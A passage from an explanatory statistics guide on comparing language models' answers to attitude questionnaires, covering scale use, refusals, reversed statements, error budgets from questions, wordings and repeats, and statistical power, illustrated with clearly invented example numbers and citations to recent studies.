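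- The ratings showed little *skew*, or lopsidedness. Under every condition fewer than 21% of them were at the bottom of the scale (a *floor effect* when many are) and fewer than 21% at the top (a *ceiling effect*).
- When they refitted their main analyses as cumulative link mixed models, almost every conclusion stayed the same. One interaction changed, as its P value fell from 0.056 to 0.018.

The viewers also rated how much they had understood, and up to 37% of those ratings were at the top of the scale. The conclusions held for this measure too. This is some evidence of robustness, but most of the differences in the study were so large that almost any method would have found them. The one result that changed was borderline, as many gaps between AI models are.

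### How language models use the scale

Language models often avoid the ends of a scale when they answer as human respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work. On average, the models' share of endpoint answers was 22 percentage points lower than the employees', and their share of midpoint answers was 17 points higher. Within one questionnaire, the models' answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for human answers. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), endpoints make up 27% of human answers but only 2.4% of those from gpt-5.4-mini. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar narrowing when models predict people's survey responses. In one large dataset, the models' answers were typically about half as spread out as the human ones.

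Such data look safe by the floor-and-ceiling test, but they come from models imitating people, and models that answer for themselves can behave very differently. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for their own views on 20 topics. They scored neutral answers as 0, "agree" or "disagree" as 0.5 and the strong versions as 1, regardless of direction. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.79 and Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 0.36. If those values applied to every question, at least 58% of Llama's answers must have been at the ends of the scale, since moderate answers alone could not raise the average above 0.5. At most 36% of Qwen's could have been. One end must therefore hold at least 29% of Llama's answers, which is well above the level that Thompson and colleagues reported for their quality ratings.

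These models are from 2024, and newer ones may answer more moderately. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral Large model tend to choose middle answers. The researchers also calculated the results for an imaginary model that always picks the exact centre of the scale. This model has no views, but it appears closer to some social groups than to others because some groups give more moderate answers. The same baseline would be useful for comparing attitude scores, because a model that uses the scale cautiously can appear to hold moderate opinions.

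Unequal spreads are harder to rule out than floor and ceiling effects, and the evidence suggests they are common. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models the same questionnaires ten times. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with its earlier answers 5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 21% of the time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that repeat reliability ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 (1 is perfect) across 31 models. Raising the temperature also widens the spread of answers, so comparing two models at different temperatures could produce a false gap like the one in the table. None of these figures measures variation between statements, which is also part of the hidden spread in a questionnaire study. A researcher should therefore compare the two models on both the variation between repeated answers and the variation between statements.

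### A model that always gives the same answer

Some models' answers hardly vary. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models, and five models returned the same number for every item. All five were open models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the model gave one constant answer for 28 of the survey outcomes.

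An ordinal analysis has trouble when a model always gives the same answer. If model B answers 5 to everything, a cumulative link model with a fixed spread fits better the higher B's hidden mean is, so the estimate of that mean grows without limit. The software may stop at an arbitrary large number with an enormous standard error. If B always answers 4 and the analysis also estimates B's spread, the estimated spread shrinks towards zero, and every hidden mean between the two thresholds around 4 fits equally well.

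A Bayesian analysis gives a finite estimate because its prior makes extreme values unlikely, but much of that estimate comes from the prior. The data still support a lower limit. For 12 answers out of 12, the Wilson interval for the true rate begins at 76%. With the thresholds above and a spread of 1, a model needs a hidden mean of at least 2.2 to answer 5 that often. A paper could reasonably report that B's position is probably above 2.2 and that this scale cannot measure how far above.

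More often, a model answers 4 to one statement and 2 to another, and repeats the same answers whenever it is asked again. The variation between repeats is then zero, so expressing the differences between statements in units of repeat noise would mean dividing by zero. The researcher can instead keep one answer per statement and use the hidden spread to describe how the model's position varies between statements.

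### The number of answer options

A longer scale seems to offer finer measurement only if the models can use it. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) adapted questions from the World Values Survey and read the probabilities that models gave to each answer. The results on ten-point scales were noisy and unstable, and Johnson merged the ten points into two categories, positive and negative. Three or four categories would have needed arbitrary cut-off points and new labels.

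The tests date from 2022 and used LaMDA and PaLM, two early Google models that are no longer available, so they are weak evidence about current models. Sunkavalli's AI judges, for example, gave stable average grades on a 1,000-point scale. Johnson observed that the models preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and avoided "rather important", regardless of meaning, and this may still be true of current models. If it is, the distance between two options depends partly on their wording, which is another reason to doubt that the steps between options are equal.

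Merging options does not correct for unequal spreads. In the table's first two rows, A answers 4 or 5 about 69% of the time and B about 60%, so A still scores higher on a simple count of agreement. Merging also hides the cause, because a yes-or-no answer gives only one percentage per model, which isn't enough to tell a lower mean from a wider spread. Separating the two takes at least three options, and checking whether the cumulative link model fits takes at least four. Five or seven options are a sensible compromise, provided that the models use most of them. A researcher who merges options can keep the original answers and merge them afterwards.

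### Refusals and "no opinion"

Models sometimes decline to answer, and the researcher must then code a refusal or leave it out. Suppose that, in the invented study, B refused all five times on the three statements with gaps of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, and the researcher had coded each refusal as 3. The same data then allow several results:

| Treatment of B's refusals | A's average | B's average | Gap |
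|---|---|---|---|
| Code them as 3 | 3.90 | 3.50 | 0.40 |
| Leave them out of B's average only | 3.90 | 3.67 | 0.23 |
| Leave the three statements out for both models | 3.67 | 3.67 | 0.00 |
| Code them as 1 | 3.90 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Code them as 5 | 3.90 | 4.00 | −0.10 |

There is no gap between the models on the nine statements they both answered. The entire 0.4 lead came from scoring B's refusals as neutral answers. Dropping the refused statements from B's average but not the other model's is also a mistake, because it compares the models on different statements. The last two rows show the widest range of results that B's missing answers could have produced.

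Kour and colleagues scored refusals in two ways in the same study. Their index of how strongly a model takes sides counts a refusal as 0, the same as a neutral answer, so a model that often refuses looks impartial. For their reliability measure, they argued that refusing differs from being neutral and put refusals on a separate axis. The distance from "neutral" to a refusal is then 0.5, the same as from "neutral" to "agree". Both choices are defensible for their purpose, but neither places a refusal on the scale from agreement to disagreement.

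*GYROval* warns against reading refusals as values, because they partly reflect regulations and safety policies that differ between jurisdictions. A refusal rate is better evidence of a model's refusal behavior than of its attitude toward the question's topic, so it can be reported beside the attitude score as a separate result instead of being counted as caution.

"No opinion" raises a milder version of the same problem. On a scale without that option, a model with no view and a model that sees equally good arguments on both sides may both choose the midpoint. Kour and colleagues offered both "neutral" and "refused" with every question, which at least separates neutral answers from refusals. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare human lives, it fell back on "no preference", which shows how much can depend on whether such an option exists.

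### Reversed statements

If agreement is always the cautious answer, a model that tends to agree will look cautious. Survey researchers call this tendency *acquiescence*, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% in people. The usual check is to include reversed statements, such as "An assistant should delete files without asking". A cautious model should disagree with these, but a model that agrees with everything will not.

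Meyer and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, F the average raw answer to the ordinary statements and R the average raw answer to the reversed ones:

attitude = m + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose all 12 invented statements make agreement the cautious answer, and the researcher adds 12 reversed ones. Model A averages 3.9 on the originals and 2.9 on the reversed statements, and model B averages 3.5 and 2.5. Both models then have an attitude score of 3.5. A has a response bias of 0.4 and B has none, so the original gap came entirely from A's tendency to agree. A model that always answers 4 would get an attitude score of 3 and a bias of 1, and the large bias is a reason not to read that 3 as a considered neutral view.

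Meyer and colleagues found that F and R were positively correlated across their 56 models, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81 on the five personality traits. In almost 21,000 people, the correlations were negative, from −0.69 to −0.82, as they should be if people respond to the content. The researchers conclude that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Some models tended towards high answers and others towards low ones, so acquiescence alone does not explain the bias.

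Forty-six of the 56 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones, but about two and a half times that of the average person. The percentages also depend on how much the models' attitudes really differ. If developers train most models towards similar personalities, their true scores will vary little, and even a modest bias will account for most of the measured variation. The 81–90% is therefore a reason to include reversed statements when comparing two leading models, but it doesn't estimate how much of the gap between them is spurious.

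Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results look more favourable. In all 31 models they retested, answers to ordinary and reversed items moved in opposite directions, and the models' average tendency to agree was only slightly higher than humans'. But the models were playing employees with different profiles, which gave each model a range of attitudes to express. A model can follow the content of its instructions well and still differ from other models mainly in response bias when it answers as itself.

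Reversed statements can introduce errors because a model may misread a negation. *Probable but Not Valid* attributes part of the apparent agreement in its models to misread reversed and negated items. Meyer and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the reversed items that contained a negation, and their correlations hardly changed. Still, "should delete files without asking" is safer wording than "should not ask before it deletes files".

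Reversed statements don't correct for unequal spreads either. If A and B both had a hidden mean of −1 on a reversed statement, A would average 2.07 and B 2.33. The usual recoding subtracts each answer from 6, which gives averages of 3.93 and 3.67 again.

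## Adding the sources of noise together

The standard error of 0.33 for the gap between models A and B includes the noise from the choice of statements and the variation between repeats. It leaves out the noise from wording, because the researcher used only one wording. Including that noise raises the standard error to about 0.41, slightly more than the gap of 0.4 itself.

### The error budget

To see where 0.41 comes from, suppose that the researcher writes several versions of the questionnaire. Each version is one wording, with its own instruction, answer format and phrasing for all the statements. The gap between A's answer and B's answer to one statement in one wording is then a sum:

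gap = average gap + question effect + wording effect + question-by-wording effect + repeat noise

The question effect is specific to a statement and appears in every wording. The wording effect shifts the gap on all statements, as when a formal instruction makes B more cautious throughout but leaves A unchanged. The question-by-wording effect shifts the gap on a single statement, for example because A responds differently to "erase" than to "delete".

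If these effects vary independently, their variances add up. Averaging divides each variance by the number of separate draws in the study. With n questions, W wordings and K repeats:

variance of the average gap = V_Q / n + V_W / W + V_QW / (n × W) + V_R / (n × W × K)

The standard error of the gap between the two models is the square root of the sum of the four variances. These are variances of the gap, so they already exclude anything that shifts both models equally.

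Suppose that the variances are 0.81 for questions, 0.0625 for wordings, 0.36 for question by wording and 0.5 for repeats. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example. The table compares the original study with one that spreads the same 60 answers per model over 30 questions and two wordings:

| Source | Variance | 12 questions, 1 wording, 5 repeats | 30 questions, 2 wordings, 1 repeat |
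|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.81 | 0.0675 | 0.0270 |
| Wordings | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0313 |
| Question by wording | 0.36 | 0.0300 | 0.0060 |
| Repeats | 0.5 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Total | | 0.1683 | 0.0726 |
| Standard error | | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Wordings have by far the smallest variance of the four sources, but in the original study they contribute almost as much noise as questions do, because there is only one wording to average over. With one wording, even an unlimited number of questions would leave a standard error of √0.0625 = 0.25.

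The budget also shows how the standard error depends on the claim. A researcher who makes a claim about one particular wording can drop V_W. The question-by-wording effect then becomes part of the difference between statements, and 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 is close to the 1.16 estimated from the 12 gaps. For the original study, the four possible claims have these standard errors:

| Claim about | Standard error |
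|---|---|
| These 12 questions in this wording | 0.09 |
| These 12 questions in any similar wording | 0.32 |
| Any similar questions in this wording | 0.33 |
| Any similar questions in any similar wording | 0.41 |

A gap of 0.4 is clearly distinguishable from zero only for the first claim.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out this way of accounting for error, which they called *generalizability theory*, in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, describes it as a way to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalizes to others that the researcher would have accepted equally. Each kind of condition, such as the wording, is a *facet*. A *G-study* estimates how much variance each facet causes, and a *D-study* uses those estimates to predict the error of a planned design.

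The theory distinguishes *relative* error, which changes the order of the things measured, from *absolute* error, which also includes shifts that affect all of them. Only relative error matters when comparing two models. If one model's own deviations on particular questions have a variance of 0.405, the gap between two such models has twice that variance, 0.81.

Kishore demonstrates the method with simulated data, in which three language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. For each combination of model and instructions, agreement between runs ranged from 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But when the choice of instructions and rating model counted as error, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74. The simulation doesn't show how large these effects are in real models, but it does show that repeated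 runs can agree closely even when the score depends heavily on the set-up.

### Estimating the parts from a pilot

A researcher can estimate the four variances from a small *crossed* pilot, in which both models answer every question in every wording. Suppose the researcher takes the 12 statements, writes four wordings and collects two repeats, for 96 answers per model. Call each statement in each wording a cell. The calculation then takes four steps, again with invented results:

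1. Calculate the variance between A's two answers in each cell and average over the cells. Do the same for B and add the two averages. The sum is V_R, here 0.50.
2. Calculate the average gap in each cell, subtract the average for its statement and the average for its wording, and add back the overall average. Square what is left, sum over the cells and divide by (12 − 1) × (4 − 1). Suppose this gives 0.61. It still contains repeat noise, so V_QW = 0.61 − 0.50 / 2 = 0.36.
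3. Calculate the variance of the 12 statement averages, here 0.9625. Then V_Q = 0.9625 − 0.61 / 4 = 0.81.
4. Calculate the variance of the four wording averages, here 0.1133. Then V_W = 0.1133 − 0.61 / 12 = 0.0625.

The subtractions are necessary because noisy averages are more spread out than the true values behind them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested a similar correction on mathematics problems with five answers each. Without the correction, the estimate of the question variance in a paired gap was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

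Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains why the pilot needs repeats. With one answer per cell, a model's particular reaction to that cell can't be distinguished from random variation between answers, so V_QW and V_R can't be estimated separately. That matters less if the main study will also use one repeat, because both variances are then divided by the same number in the budget and only their sum is needed.

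The weak point of the pilot is step 4, which estimates a variance from four numbers. If the effects follow a bell curve and other noise is small, the typical error of a variance estimated from W wordings is √(2 / (W − 1)) times the true variance. This is 100% for three wordings, 63% for six and 47% for ten. Adding questions or repeats does not reduce this error.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a simulation of 200 studies with 210 responses and three phrasings of the scoring instruction. The estimated phrasing variance averaged 0.177, close to the true 0.175, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183 across studies. Kishore's estimate from four wordings was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

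In the invented pilot, a comparable interval for V_W would run from zero to about 1.5, so the original study's standard error could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.3, and the figure of 0.41 is a rough guess. A pilot might even give a negative estimate of V_W. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but such an estimate would be poor evidence that wording has no effect.

Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases, checked by two experts. A researcher who can't do that could calculate the standard error for several plausible values of V_W and check whether the conclusion changes.

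### Adding questions without adding wordings

The ordinary paired standard error comes from the spread of the gaps across questions. A wording effect shifts all of these gaps together and adds nothing to their spread, so the ordinary formula misses it. As the number of questions grows, the ordinary standard error shrinks towards zero while the wording noise stays the same. For a study with one wording and one repeat, the invented variances give:

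| Questions | Ordinary standard error | Standard error with wording noise | How often the ordinary 95% interval contains the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 90% |
| 60 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 72% |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 25% |

The true gap here is the average gap over all similar questions and wordings. Using a thousand questions instead of 12 gives a much better estimate of that gap but a far more misleading interval.

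Solomon Messing found the same pattern in simulations for *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, first posted in April 2026. Messing's budget has the same structure as the one above but adds terms for temperature and for the AI judge, a language model that scores the answers. It includes interactions between pairs of factors, such as a judge scoring a particular item unusually high or low. Temperature, like the choice of model, counts as fixed.

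One application used AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models each responded to 36 prompts, and Messing removed three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three AI judges each classified every response as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 verdicts cost about $12.

Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 43.9% of the total variance. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Messing projects that doubling the number of responses would cut the variance of the average by 38.7%, while using only one judge would raise it by 106%. Using three judges and three wordings without repeats would halve the standard error of the simplest design at nine times the cost. The full experiment would reduce it by only a further 3%, at 120 times the cost.

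These percentages depend on the analysis and the judges. The judges called 94% of the responses safe, and switching to the log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100%, raised the judge-by-response share from 44% to 87%. In another check, that share was 24% for the original judges and 61% for three leading proprietary ones. Judge disagreement mattered in all of these analyses, but no single percentage is reliable enough to use in planning another study.

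The second application was MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance in single answers and wordings for 0.5%, but the error in an average also depends on how many of each are sampled. With 200 questions and one wording, the questions contribute 43.4/200, or 0.22, and the wording contributes 0.5/1, or 0.5, which is more than twice as much. This helps explain why Messing could halve the error at equal cost in a resampling test with a pool of 200 questions. Single-wording designs stopped improving once they had used the whole pool, while Messing's continued to improve by averaging over wordings.

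In the safety test, the ordinary standard error was 43% too small. The 95% intervals based on it contained the target value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals based on the full budget. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, the ordinary intervals contained the target value only 49% of the time.

MMLU was a milder case. The ordinary standard error was 57% too small for a claim that also generalizes over wordings and tested models. But the ordinary intervals had 93% coverage for each tested model's own average, because wording had little effect on two of the three models. So using only one wording doesn't always make a study's ordinary interval badly wrong.

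Unmeasured noise also lets developers inflate their scores through selective reporting. Messing used the variances from the ideology ratings to simulate a developer who tries ten configurations and publishes the best result. On a scale from 1 to 5, the published score was on average 0.26 points too high. Averaging over five wordings and three judges cut this inflation by 46%.

### Repeats compared with questions

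Wang, by contrast, found that repeats usually contribute more noise than questions do. Wang used results from more than 100,000 pairs of models on right-or-wrong tests and split the variance of each paired gap between the two sources. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from repeats.

When repeats are the larger source, averaging them helps a great deal, especially in a paired comparison. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems:

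| Analysis | Standard error of the gap (percentage points) | Gap needed for P < 0.05 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Wang suggests that question noise is small in these comparisons because most language models learn from similar data by similar methods and so find the same problems hard. The relative size of question noise and repeat noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, repeat noise was larger than question noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. The total barely changed, as expected from Miller's argument against lowering the temperature.

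Keller and colleagues make a related split in their NIST report using *generalized linear mixed models*, which are mixed models adapted to outcomes such as right or wrong. NIST describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%, one about tables of penguin data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a penguin question than when they repeated a logic question, but their success varied more from one penguin question to another.

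An average of 83% fixes the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14, so the two parts of that variance tend to move in opposite directions. The researcher would gain more from repeats on the logic task and more from new questions on the penguin task, though the averages don't show this. With answers on a five-point scale, the average doesn't fix the total variance.

According to NIST, when a claim is about a wider population of questions, mixed models can give narrower valid intervals than simple averages. The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, some of which the researcher can check against the data.

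*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian version for evaluations with several levels, such as repeats within questions and questions within topics. It is useful for small studies because it estimates each topic partly from its own data and partly from the other topics, so a topic with three questions doesn't get an extreme estimate just because of three unusual answers.

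The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where the framework originated, tried it on three kinds of evaluation. AISI's *HiBayES* summary reports that, in a comparison of two models, the framework found differences similar to those from ordinary t tests but gave more detail about their size and uncertainty. It also handled tasks that models always or never solved, which cause trouble for simpler methods.

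For the invented study, either kind of mixed model could replace the four-step calculation and would handle missing answers better. Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, and no variance changed by more than 0.001. Refusals are rarely random, though, so an AI model that refuses the most sensitive statements could still distort the result. A more advanced statistical model also can't estimate wording noise from a study with only one wording. With only three or four wordings, a Bayesian estimate of V_W would depend heavily on the prior.

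### Why the studies disagree

In Messing's safety test, the largest source of noise was judge disagreement. In most of Wang's comparisons it was variation between repeats, and in *Clash of Languages* it was variation between prompts. These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things.

Messing's MMLU figures describe the scores of single models, whereas Wang studied gaps between two models on the same questions, where shared difficulty cancels. The correlation between models therefore affects how the sources of noise rank by size. In the invented study, if A's and B's long-run question averages correlated at 0.8 instead of about 0.2, the question part of the gap's variance would fall from 1.16 to about 0.3, half of the 0.6 assumed for repeats. Wang's result may not carry over to attitudes, where the correlation may be lower.

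The sources of noise also depend on the scoring method. In the safety test, an AI judge interprets each response, and "wording" refers to the wording of the judge's instruction. A questionnaire that models answer with a digit has no judge noise because no judge is involved. If a researcher has another model rate free-text opinions, the noise budget also needs terms for the judge.

The studies also varied the prompt by very different amounts. Messing asked Claude Opus 4.6 for rephrasings with the same meaning and treats the resulting wording variance as a lower bound, because people might write more varied versions. *Clash of Languages* used different writing assignments, not paraphrases. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide wording noise, while paraphrases that change what the question measures inflate it. V_W is therefore meaningful only for a stated range of wordings. For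 a claim about caution, that range might include any instruction a competent researcher could have written for the same questionnaire.

A study of averages needs fewer samples per question than a study of whole distributions. This is partly why Libovický recommends at least 100 samples per question, while a single sample is often the best choice under the error budget.

### Spending a fixed number of answers

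An extra repeat reduces only the last term of the budget, whereas an extra question reduces that term and two others. For a claim about a wider population of questions, a new question therefore always reduces noise at least as much as another repeat, even when variation between repeats is the largest source of noise. Wang's advice to average many answers is most useful when the benchmark is fixed and nobody can add questions. A questionnaire author can usually add them, although new statements take time to write and near-copies of old ones add little.

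The best balance between questions and wordings depends on their variances. With one repeat and N answers per model, the standard error is smallest when:

W = √(V_W × N / V_Q)

For the invented study this gives √(0.0625 × 60 / 0.81) ≈ 2.2 wordings, and the exact number is not critical:

| Questions × wordings × repeats | Answers per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 × 5 | 60 | 0.41 |
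| 60 × 1 × 1 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 30 × 2 × 1 | 60 | 0.27 |
| 20 × 3 × 1 | 60 | 0.28 |
| 12 × 5 × 1 | 60 | 0.31 |

A researcher with only 12 statements can use the last design, which replaces the five repeats with five wordings. This lowers the standard error from 0.41 to 0.31 without adding statements or answers.

The pilot needs to cross questions with wordings to separate their effects, but the main study doesn't. It could give each model 60 statements once, with 12 randomly assigned to each of five wordings. Both models would get each statement in the same wording, so the comparison would still be paired. The variance is then (0.81 + 0.36 + 0.5) / 60 + 0.0625 / 5, and the standard error falls to 0.20.

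If every statement had its own wording, drawn at random from a large pool, the standard error would be 0.17. The ordinary paired formula would include the wording noise without a pilot, because the wording effects would vary from statement to statement. But the researcher could not tell how much of the noise came from the wordings. The pool would also have to be varied, because if sixty wordings all shared one answer scale, the standard error would still leave out the effect of that scale.

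## What a study of a given size can detect

If models A and B truly differed by 0.4 of a point, the original study would have only about a 16% chance of finding a significant difference, based on the error budget's standard error of 0.41. The first calculation gave 59% because it used a standard error of 0.18, which assumes that all 60 answers are independent.

### The minimum detectable difference

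An estimated gap is significant at the 5% level when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Repeated studies would scatter their estimates around the true gap in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So for 80% of studies to clear the threshold, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × standard error

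A study can find a smaller gap than this, but its chance of doing so is below 80%. For the original design the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.15 points, more than a quarter of the distance from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table gives the figures for several designs, using the same invented variances as before:

| Design | Answers per model | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference | Power for a true gap of 0.4 |
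|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 questions, 1 wording, 5 repeats | 60 | 0.41 | 1.15 | 16% |
| 12 questions, 1 wording, 100 repeats | 1,200 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 17% |
| 1,000 questions, 1 wording | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 35% |
| 30 questions, each in 2 wordings | 60 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 32% |
| 60 questions, each in its own wording | 60 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 65% |
| 80 questions, each in 8 wordings | 640 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 82% |
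| 85 questions, each in its own wording | 85 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 80% |

Detecting a gap of 0.4 takes about 80 statements if the researcher puts each one in the same 8 wordings, or about 640 answers per model. If each statement instead gets a new wording from a varied pool, 85 answers per model are enough. Both designs need about seven times as many statements as the original 12, and statements are harder to obtain than answers.

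The original study has enough power for the narrowest claim, which covers only these 12 statements in this wording. At that scope, the standard error is 0.09, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.26, and the power to detect a gap of 0.4 is 99%.

These figures are all approximate. The multiplier of 2.8 assumes a known standard error, and a t test on only 12 gaps needs one of about 3.1. A small pilot also gives a very uncertain estimate of the wording variance. If the original study's standard error could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.3, its minimum detectable difference could be from 0.9 to 3.6 points.

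Miller turns the formula round to give the number of questions:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the gap on one question) / (gap to detect)²

The 7.85 is the square of about 2.8. The gap is also squared in the formula, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. In Miller's example, for right-or-wrong tests, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. That figure uses the variance of 1/9, which looks like a mistake. With 1/12, the number is about 730.

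This formula does not account for noise from wording. For the invented study it gives 82 questions, which is right for a claim about one wording. If the claim covers other wordings too, no number of questions in a single wording is enough, because wording noise alone keeps the minimum detectable difference at 0.70 or higher.

### Power in earlier language research

Low statistical power was a problem in language research before researchers began surveying chatbots. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated what size of difference popular test sets could detect. WNLI, a test with 147 items, had a minimum detectable difference of about 5.3 percentage points, while the papers that claimed an improvement on it reported 1.7 points on average. They estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements they collected across several tests came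 from adequately powered comparisons.

They also examined studies in which people rate the output of two systems on a Likert scale, which are closer to an attitude questionnaire. They found 117 such comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 conference. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. Given the rating variance typical of their larger datasets, this design was underpowered for any difference below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. This figure does not apply directly to repeated answers from one model, because those answers may not vary in the ways that human raters disagree.

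A researcher can estimate power by simulation, as Card and colleagues do. The researcher assumes a true gap between the models and a set of variances, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and runs the planned test on each. Power is the share of datasets with a significant result in the right direction. This works for designs that no simple formula fits, such as a five-point scale on which one model gives mostly 5s. The assumptions are hard to choose, and Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of them.

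### Significant gaps from small studies are too large

Suppose again that the true gap is 0.4 and the standard error is 0.41. An estimate is significant only above 1.96 × 0.41 ≈ 0.80, so every significant estimate is at least twice the true gap. On average, the significant estimates are about 1.0, or 2.5 times the true gap. A researcher who publishes only significant results will therefore greatly overstate the gap, even with an honest analysis.

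Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe this as a general problem of small, noisy studies. They recommend calculating two things besides power. One is the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The other is the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. For the original design:

| True gap | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
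|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 9.7 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 4.9 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.4 | almost none |
| 1.15 | 80% | 1.1 | almost none |

*Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) explains that when power is below 50%, the threshold for significance is larger than the true effect, so no significant estimate can be accurate. Significant estimates often have the wrong sign only when power is below about 10%.

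Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a published finding that attractive parents have more daughters. In a sample of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference. But other research on sex ratios has mostly found differences of about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, this sample would be too small to estimate it reliably, and a significant result would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

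A power calculation needs an assumed true effect that comes from outside the study. Using the study's own estimate is circular, because an estimate that is too high by chance would also make the study look more powerful than it is. In the invented example, the observed gap and the assumed true gap are both 0.4, but the power calculation uses only the assumed true gap. In practice, a researcher could take plausible gaps from larger studies of similar questions.

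For the same reason, nobody can correct a published gap by dividing it by its exaggeration ratio. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the ratio at about 2.9 for a study with 13% power, but adds that in practice both numbers are unknown. According to *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Gelman has written that he considers these calculations mainly rhetorical. The post contrasts this with the 2014 paper, which recommends them much more forcefully. The calculations work well as a warning that a surprisingly large gap from a small study is often large because the study was small.

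### The argument for almost unlimited power

Since answers from a model cost very little, collecting more of them is an apparent way to raise power. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proposes models as a substitute for human participants and argues that such studies can reach "arbitrarily high power" at almost no extra cost. In Yang's example, where the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 100 people has 52% power, and one with 1,000 model answers has more than 99.9%.

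The theorem behind this example is correct. In a z test with a known variance, power rises with the number of independent observations. But a thousand repeats of one questionnaire are not independent observations of a model's general attitude, because they share the same questions and wording. Ten times as many repeats would raise the invented study's power from 16% to 17%, and unlimited repeats would leave it at 17%, because the questions and wording alone contribute a standard error of 0.40. Treating the repeats as independent would appear to give the power Yang promises, but it would also bring back the false alarms of the pooled calculation.

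Yang acknowledges a version of this limit. If a model's bias is as large as the effect of interest, no sample size is enough, and under the paper's procedure the researcher should stop. Using a single wording acts like such a bias, because it shifts every answer in the study the same way. Yang also recommends repeating the calibration with reworded prompts and shuffled options, which would help expose this shift.

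In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing found a similar limit with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of model answers. As the number of items grew, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often, while intervals that included the other sources of noise still contained it 95% of the time.

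The low cost of collecting a model's answers is still useful because it lets a study put 85 statements to the model in 85 wordings, which would be a lot to ask of a human respondent.

### A study with a power calculation

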